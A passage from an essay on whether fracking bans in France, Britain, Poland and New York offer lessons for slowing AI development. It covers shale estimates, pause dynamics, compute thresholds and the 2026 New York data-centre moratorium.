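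Colorado voters sided with the industry in November 2018, but the state later tightened its drilling rules. Proposition 112 would have required new wells to be at least 2,500 feet (760 metres) from occupied buildings and from places such as parks and creeks. The existing distances were 500 feet for homes and 1,000 feet for schools. AP (2018) reported that the industry's allies pointed to a state analysis showing that the measure would close 85% of non-federal land to drilling. Voters rejected it by 55.1% to 44.9%, according to the certified count in Ballotpedia's *Colorado Proposition 112*. Within months, the legislature gave local governments more power over drilling, and in 2020 the state regulator adopted a 2,000-foot setback with exceptions.

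Opinion nationally was no more favourable to fracking than in Denton. In 2020 Pew found that 60% of Americans opposed expanding fracking and 37% favoured it. Opposition had fallen to 51% in Pew's 2025 survey. Opponents needed a government willing to act on their side, and they seldom found one where the industry already paid royalties, wages and taxes.

### How much gas did France and Britain have?

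Most shale gas estimates measured either gas in place or the technically recoverable resource. Gas in place is all the gas in the rock, most of which will stay there. The technically recoverable resource is the part that existing methods could extract, even if doing so would be unprofitable. Newspapers often reported these estimates as if they measured wealth, but only drilling can show how much gas is worth extracting, and that amount changes with the price of gas.

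The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) estimated in 2011 that companies could recover 180 trillion cubic feet (about 5.1 trillion cubic metres) of shale gas in France, enough to cover the country's gas consumption for about a century. In 2013 it cut the estimate to 137 trillion cubic feet. The estimate for the south-east, the region of the protests and the cancelled permits, fell much more, from 104 trillion cubic feet to 7 trillion. Nearly all the rest of the 2013 estimate was for the Paris Basin. No company tested any of these estimates by fracking a shale gas well.

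Estimates for Britain changed even more. The British Geological Survey's central estimate in 2013 was 1,329 trillion cubic feet of gas in place in the Bowland Shale of northern and central England. If companies could recover a tenth of that, they could meet British demand for nearly 50 years. In 2019 researchers at the University of Nottingham and the Survey heated samples of the rock in a laboratory and estimated about 140 trillion cubic feet in place. A tenth of that would last about five years. They had few samples, and Cuadrilla disputed the result.

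Cuadrilla's well at Preston New Road showed little about how much gas Britain gave up, because the tremor rules had allowed the company to fracture only a small part of the well. In tests, it produced a steady 100,000 cubic feet a day, while a good Pennsylvania well starts at several million. Even if British wells had been productive, companies would have sold the gas in a market connected to the rest of Europe, so the likely gains were tax revenue, jobs and fewer imports rather than much cheaper gas.

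Egmont Institute (2014), a Belgian think tank, wrote that the European estimates "are not reliable". A government reading them in 2011 could reasonably have believed that it was refusing a fortune, but it had no good way to know whether it was.

### What happened when Poland said yes

Poland provides the best available evidence of how much European governments gave up by banning fracking. In 2011 the EIA estimated that Poland had 187 trillion cubic feet of recoverable shale gas, slightly more than France. The Polish government wanted to depend less on Russia and issued more than a hundred exploration licences to companies including ExxonMobil, Chevron and ConocoPhillips.

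The Polish Geological Institute examined old drilling records in 2012 and put the most likely range at 12 to 27 trillion cubic feet. Companies then drilled about 70 exploratory wells, which produced too little gas to be profitable. ExxonMobil left in 2012, Chevron announced its departure in January 2015, and ConocoPhillips followed later that year. Poland has never produced shale gas commercially.

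Protesters in the village of Żurawlów blockaded a Chevron site and counted the company's departure as a victory. Cantoni and colleagues describe how their story became a heroic myth for environmental movements elsewhere. But companies that had met no such blockade also left, so poor wells and falling oil and gas prices more likely explain why the companies left.

| Country | Early estimate (trillion cubic feet) | Later estimate (trillion cubic feet) | Results of drilling |
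|---|---|---|---|
| France | 180 recoverable (2011) | 137 recoverable (2013) | No shale gas wells fractured |
| Britain (Bowland Shale) | 1,329 in place (2013) | About 140 in place (2019) | Three wells fractured; no commercial production |
| Poland | 187 recoverable (2011) | 12–27 recoverable (2012) | About 70 wells; no commercial production |

Poland's failure doesn't prove that French or British wells would have failed too, because shale varies widely even within one basin. Seventy wells is also a small trial. Mitchell Energy spent nearly two decades on the Barnett Shale before it found a profitable method. Still, companies chose to stop in Poland despite strong encouragement to continue, so France and Britain may have given up little more than the chance to find out whether their own shale was worth drilling.

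### What New York gave up

New York's loss is easier to estimate because the same shale continues into Pennsylvania, where companies did extract the gas. Boslett and colleagues used house prices to measure the loss. A house with mineral rights should sell for more if buyers expect royalties, and for less if they expect noise and polluted water. New York's 2008 moratorium changed those expectations without changing the amount of fracking in the state, which remained zero.

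The researchers compared home sales before and after the moratorium in three New York counties and two Pennsylvania counties, using only properties within five miles of the border and above shale of similar thickness. They focused on homes with private water wells, which are mostly rural and have enough space for drilling. In the Pennsylvania sample, 99.8% of the drilling took place in such areas. After the moratorium, these New York homes lost 23.1% of their value relative to similar homes across the border. Less restrictive samples gave losses of 10% to 21%.

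The 23.1% fall in prices measures the value that people placed on drilling only if the moratorium took buyers from certainty that drilling would happen to certainty that it would not. If it only cut the expected chance of drilling from 80% to 20%, the same fall would imply that certain drilling was worth about 38% of a home's value. This reading also assumes that buyers judged the benefits and harms correctly. American gas sold for about $11 per million British thermal units in the month of the moratorium but averaged under $3 in 2012, so some of the royalties that people expected in 2008 would never have arrived.

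*The Housing Market Impacts of Shale Gas Development* (Muehlenbachs, Spiller and Timmins, 2015) found large losses in value for homes on well water near shale wells in the same two states, and smaller gains for homes with piped water. Boslett and colleagues think the results differ because many of those homes were in western Pennsylvania, where earlier owners had often sold the mineral rights separately. The two studies also measure different things. Drilling can raise prices across a district where most owners expect a lease and still lower the value of homes next to the well.

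The effect on jobs is less clear. *The Economic Impact of Shale Gas Development* (Cosgrove, LaFave and colleagues, 2015) compared three heavily drilled Pennsylvania counties with nine nearby New York counties from 2001 to 2013. Drilling added about 308 jobs per county in natural resources and mining, and 136 in construction. The estimated gain in total employment was about 830 jobs per county, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 1,600 to a gain of 3,300. This result is statistically insignificant, so total employment could have risen or fallen. The paper also reports an offsetting loss in manufacturing, but that loss is significant only when the comparison leaves out the New York counties on the border, which may have benefited from drilling in Pennsylvania.

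Forecasts had been much higher. One industry-funded study attributed over 44,000 Pennsylvania jobs to shale gas in 2009 alone. Cosgrove and colleagues applied the results of later research from other states and got about 2,200. *Unconventional Oil and Gas Development's Impact on State and Local Economies*, published in *Choices*, estimates about 46,000 jobs in total from 2004 to 2013, under 1% of the state's jobs. The economist Timothy Considine, who co-wrote the industry-funded study, also forecast that New York and its localities would gain $1.4 billion in tax revenue if the moratorium lapsed, equal to about 1% of one year's state budget at the time.

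The state as a whole therefore gave up a modest amount, while some rural landowners lost a large part of what they had expected their property to be worth. None of these studies puts a value on avoided methane emissions or on harms to people outside the border counties, so they can't show whether the ban was worth its cost.

### Did fracking itself slow down?

Fracking grew quickly in the United States while these governments were refusing it. Shale gas production there rose from about 8 trillion cubic feet in 2011 to nearly 30 trillion in 2023, when it made up more than three-quarters of the country's gas output. *Regulating innovation* (McGowan, 2014) compared American regulation with the responses of five European countries and concluded that the American rules had favoured the industry's development. European bans did not change those rules, and American companies already had a large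 market at home.

American companies began shipping liquefied natural gas from the Gulf Coast in 2016, and by 2024 the United States supplied about 45% of the European Union's liquefied gas imports. Germany had no terminal to receive these cargoes until December 2022, when it began opening several to replace Russian pipeline gas. It has since bought most of its liquefied gas from the United States. Britain and France are also large customers. The cargoes mix gas from different wells, but most of it comes from shale.

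France also briefly objected to importing fracked gas. In 2020 Engie, an energy company partly owned by the French state, dropped a planned contract with the Texas exporter NextDecade after the government raised concerns about emissions from shale gas. In May 2022, with Russian supplies in doubt, Engie signed a 15-year contract with the same company.

New York gets much of its gas by pipeline from Pennsylvania, some of it from wells just across the border. In November 2025 its regulators approved another pipeline, which they had rejected in 2020, to bring Pennsylvania gas to New York City.

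## How far does the lesson carry over to AI?

The fracking bans show that a government can keep a profitable technology off its own territory for over a decade. They provide much less evidence about slowing a technology worldwide, which is what people who fear a global catastrophe from AI want to do.

### Testing the four claims

Of Grace's claims, the fracking cases best support the one that regulators can obstruct an industry without understanding it well. France's Parliament stopped shale gas exploration within months of the first large protests, and New York kept drillers out for years while it updated an old review. Germany tried to be more selective by allowing research wells, but it got none. The English and New York definitions of fracking left gaps, but companies have made little use of them so far.

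The dates also support Grace's view that restraint can last longer than a couple of years. But governments learned little in that time. The German commission had no local wells to study, and Britain's traffic-light rule did not prevent the 2019 tremor. A ban removes the industry that would otherwise fund safety research and give researchers something to study. One objection she lists is that AI safety work may be most useful just before someone builds the dangerous system, in which case an early halt would gain little.

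The history of fracking restrictions only partly supports her claim that local rules can add up to global coordination. Restrictions spread without a treaty. Bulgaria banned fracking six months after France, and bans spread between neighbouring American cities. But they never spread to the largest producer, and China and Argentina also extract shale gas.

That also weakens her claim about convergence between different cultures. Most of the governments that refused fracking were elected ones in Europe and North America, where worried voters could punish them. We can't infer from their decisions whether China would show similar caution about AI.

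The fracking record also fits Grace's guess that slowing a technology is easier before people stand to make a fortune from it. Bans were rarer in New York towns with a history of drilling, and Texas overrode Denton's ban. AI companies now have large revenues and investors, so a government trying to stop them would be closer to Denton's position than to France's.

### Did the bans slow the frontier?

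The companies at the frontier of shale fracking were American. The French and German bans on their technique did not slow them, and their output kept growing.

Restricting a technology's use can also slow its development. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (Korzekwa, 2023) gives nuclear power as an example. Reactors were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition cut construction from around 1970. Builders then had fewer chances to learn how to make reactors cheap and safe. Fracking companies, by contrast, kept gaining experience in Texas and Pennsylvania. The European bans may have prevented companies from learning how to work European shale, which differs from American shale, but that is a much smaller effect.

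Jeffrey Heninger, who researched AI Impacts' three finished cases, thinks governments can stop innovation more easily than the spread of an existing technology. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), he argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities. These clusters are hard to build, so if regulation destroys one, another usually doesn't form in a different country. Copying is easier because the designs already exist and the benefits are clear. He points out that countries building new nuclear plants still use designs from before 1970, even though American regulation didn't apply to them.

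Fracking doesn't test either half of this argument, because no government shut down the American cluster and France did not try to keep the technique from a country that wanted it. France only had to control drilling on its own land, which is easier than denying a technology to a determined rival. If Heninger is right, nuclear power is the better precedent for AI, and the regulation that matters most would have to cover the leading developers, many of which are in the San Francisco Bay Area.

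### Moving the work elsewhere

France's shale gas is still in the ground if a later parliament wants it, but AI researchers can emigrate, and they can copy a finished model to another country in hours. A government that stops AI work therefore risks losing the industry permanently, perhaps to a less careful country.

Heninger accepts that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research and that software is easy to transmit, but argues that governments can enforce a law based on where researchers live as well as where they work, and that the United States takes a broad view of where its law applies. The most advanced models also need a lot of computing power, which is expensive and easy to track. At several stages of the chip supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. This is a good argument as long as dangerous models continue to need that much computing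 power.

Germany could keep its fracking ban partly because it could import American gas, and AI services cross borders more easily than gas does. A country that banned the training of large models but let its residents use foreign ones would give up fairly little, so its ban might last as long as France's fracking ban. But it would also do about as little to slow AI elsewhere as France's ban did to slow fracking.

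Importing countries have some influence over producers. France's objections, for example, delayed Engie's contract for Texan gas. A country with a large market could similarly refuse AI products from companies that ignored safety rules. But Engie signed once Russian supplies were in doubt, so this kind of pressure may fail when the product becomes hard to do without.

### Local and global harm

England's moratorium protects Lancashire from fracking tremors even if Texas keeps fracking, but it has little effect on methane in the atmosphere. People who worry about AI causing human extinction face a worse version of the methane problem, because a moratorium in one country would not protect it from AI built in another.

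Korzekwa points out that most earlier technologies carried risks that grew with the amount built. A person worried about nuclear waste probably thinks that two power plants are about twice as bad as one. With AI, a single powerful system might endanger the whole world. He concludes that, if so, even restraint as strong as that on nuclear power "still will not be adequate". Worldwide, fracking has been restrained much less than nuclear power.

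He raises this as a possibility, and many of AI's harms do grow with use. Local rules can reduce the noise around a data centre or the number of employers using AI to screen job applicants. Slowing the leading companies would delay even catastrophic risks if few others could build the systems that pose them. The delay would last only until the next-best developers caught up, which could be soon.

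### Competition and profit

Governments fear that a rival could dominate them by getting ahead in AI, while a country that refuses to frack does not expect a rival to dominate it by producing more gas. Grace cites the blogger Scott Alexander's objection that slowing AI would mostly hold back the United States and let less careful developers win the race.

She replies with some simple games in which two players each choose whether to build a powerful AI. A player who builds spends one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten from the other. But if anyone builds, everything might be destroyed, and then both players lose ten units instead. Suppose the chance of destruction is 50%. If the other player holds back, building loses one unit on average and holding back loses nothing. If the other player builds, building loses six and holding back loses ten. Each player therefore does best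 by copying the other. Whatever the other player does, building is better if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and holding back is better if it is above 90%.

Grace made these numbers up, and governments disagree about the real risk. Her games show that competition doesn't always make racing sensible. They also show why fracking is a poor guide here, since France could ban fracking without knowing what other countries would do.

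Shale companies mostly fought the restrictions on them, whereas some AI companies now want a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* mentions a call by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for coordination on pacing the most advanced work. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to adopt common limits on their models' capabilities and not cross each limit until they are better able to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Still, supporting a limit that also binds competitors is much easier than stopping alone, and neither proposal had become a binding agreement by early December 2026.

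Profits may also make AI harder to restrain. Korzekwa expected companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and cited Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as a sign that investors agreed. Shale drillers had enough political influence to get Denton's ban overturned even though they often lost money, so AI companies could be much stronger opponents of restrictions.

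But pharmaceutical companies capture a lot of value too, and they still have to wait for regulators to approve their drugs. Korzekwa thinks this works partly because regulators take the blame for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good. New York's health department had similar incentives when it advised against fracking in 2014. To get the same caution with AI, governments would need to give a regulator the power to withhold permission.

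### Would a pause store up faster progress?

Some people who worry about AI also worry that a pause would make it more dangerous. Suppose a government halted work on more capable models for five years while chips kept improving. When the halt ended, companies could use the better chips to make several years' progress very quickly, leaving less time to study each new model. AI researchers call this stored-up potential a hardware overhang.

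In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Heninger reports finding no good precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress. The closest was the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963, then rose rapidly when drivers got access to jet engines, which had meanwhile been developed for military aircraft. Even then, speeds did not quite return to the earlier trend.

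He suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with strict rules. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that looks unpromising, and the workers are slow to return. AI companies also buy so many advanced chips that a halt to AI would probably slow progress in chips.

Fracking was slow to restart after governments lifted restrictions. Britain ended its first pause in December 2012, but Cuadrilla did not fracture another shale well for almost six years. Nova Scotia's repeal did not set off a rush to drill either. These slow restarts are weak evidence about AI, because a gas company needs sites, permits and rigs before it can produce anything, while an AI company with enough chips could begin a larger training run almost immediately. Heninger's point about investors and workers would matter more the longer a pause lasted.

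### The data centre moratoria

In 2026 New York paused large data centres with the method it had used on fracking. On 14 July Governor Hochul signed Executive Order 62, the first statewide pause on new hyperscale data centres, which are very large computing sites of the kind used to train and run AI models. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), the order pauses the state's discretionary environmental permits for any data centre able to use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until another state agency completes a generic environmental impact statement, the same kind of review that kept fracking companies waiting from 2008.

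Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) describes a delay of up to one year. Hochul has also spoken of about a year, but according to Foley & Lardner the order sets no fixed deadline. The fracking review took far longer than a year. There may be more pressure to finish the data center review, because many developers are already waiting. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that large projects seeking a grid connection in the state had requested nearly 12,000 megawatts by May, over 8,000 of which joined the queue in 2025.

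The legislature wanted a stricter pause, and on 4 June it passed a bill for a one-year moratorium on state permits for new data centres with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Hochul issued her own order before acting on the bill. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that the bill had still not reached her on 2 December.

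Maine would have acted first, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the moratorium its legislature passed in April because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill. Legislators in at least a dozen states have proposed moratoria. Some of the people who campaigned against fracking are now campaigning against data centres. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that fought for New York's fracking ban, organised a letter in December 2025 in which more than 230 groups asked Congress to halt new data centres nationwide.

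These campaigns are mostly about electricity bills, water and noise. New York's review covers the power grid, water supply, air quality and nearby communities. If the state decides it can manage those problems, it will have no reason under this review to keep the pause, however dangerous the AI models might be.

The obvious objection is that companies will build in another state. This is a bigger problem than it was with fracking, because New York's gas stayed underground when the drillers went to Pennsylvania, whereas a data centre in Pennsylvania can do the same work as one in New York. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* cites a supporter of the order who said it would put pressure on other states' legislators and governors to follow. That is plausible, since fracking bans spread between neighbouring cities. But they didn't spread to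 the states that most wanted the industry, and data centre developers need only a few willing states with enough power.

### Would fewer sites mean slower AI?

Even a national limit on large sites might do less than its supporters hope. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Some of them were among the most capable models available at the time. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, his colleague Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. He added that computing power was still an important foundation for AI research.

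By a rough calculation, a site just under New York's 50-megawatt threshold could run about 33,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design. At typical efficiency, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in about three months, and newer chips would be faster. A company could therefore train a model that requires that much computation without being subject to the pause. At the legislature's 20-megawatt threshold, the same training would take about seven months with H100s.

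Laws that define fracking by fluid volume have a similar weakness, but an AI threshold based on computing goes out of date faster. A thousand cubic metres of fluid has much the same effect on a given rock from year to year, while better algorithms let companies get more from the same amount of computing. Anthropic has supported using 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for deciding which models to regulate. Since June it has recommended 10²⁵, and McCandlish wants regulators to also consider a model's abilities. Inspectors would also have to know what a site was doing, and Korzekwa warned that a data centre training an AI may be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine.

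backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing sites. If a dangerous model needs less computing power than expected, a smaller and unmonitored site might be able to train one. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" Claude models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Monitoring could still work if the most dangerous abilities appeared only in those larger models.

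Companies also need computing power to discover better algorithms, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the pace of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research computing to the power 0.45. In this model, halving a company's research computing without changing its labour would slow its software progress by about 27%. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours restricting computing for research. New York's order does not restrict the computing that companies already have, so it could slow their research only by limiting how much they add, and only if they could not build elsewhere.
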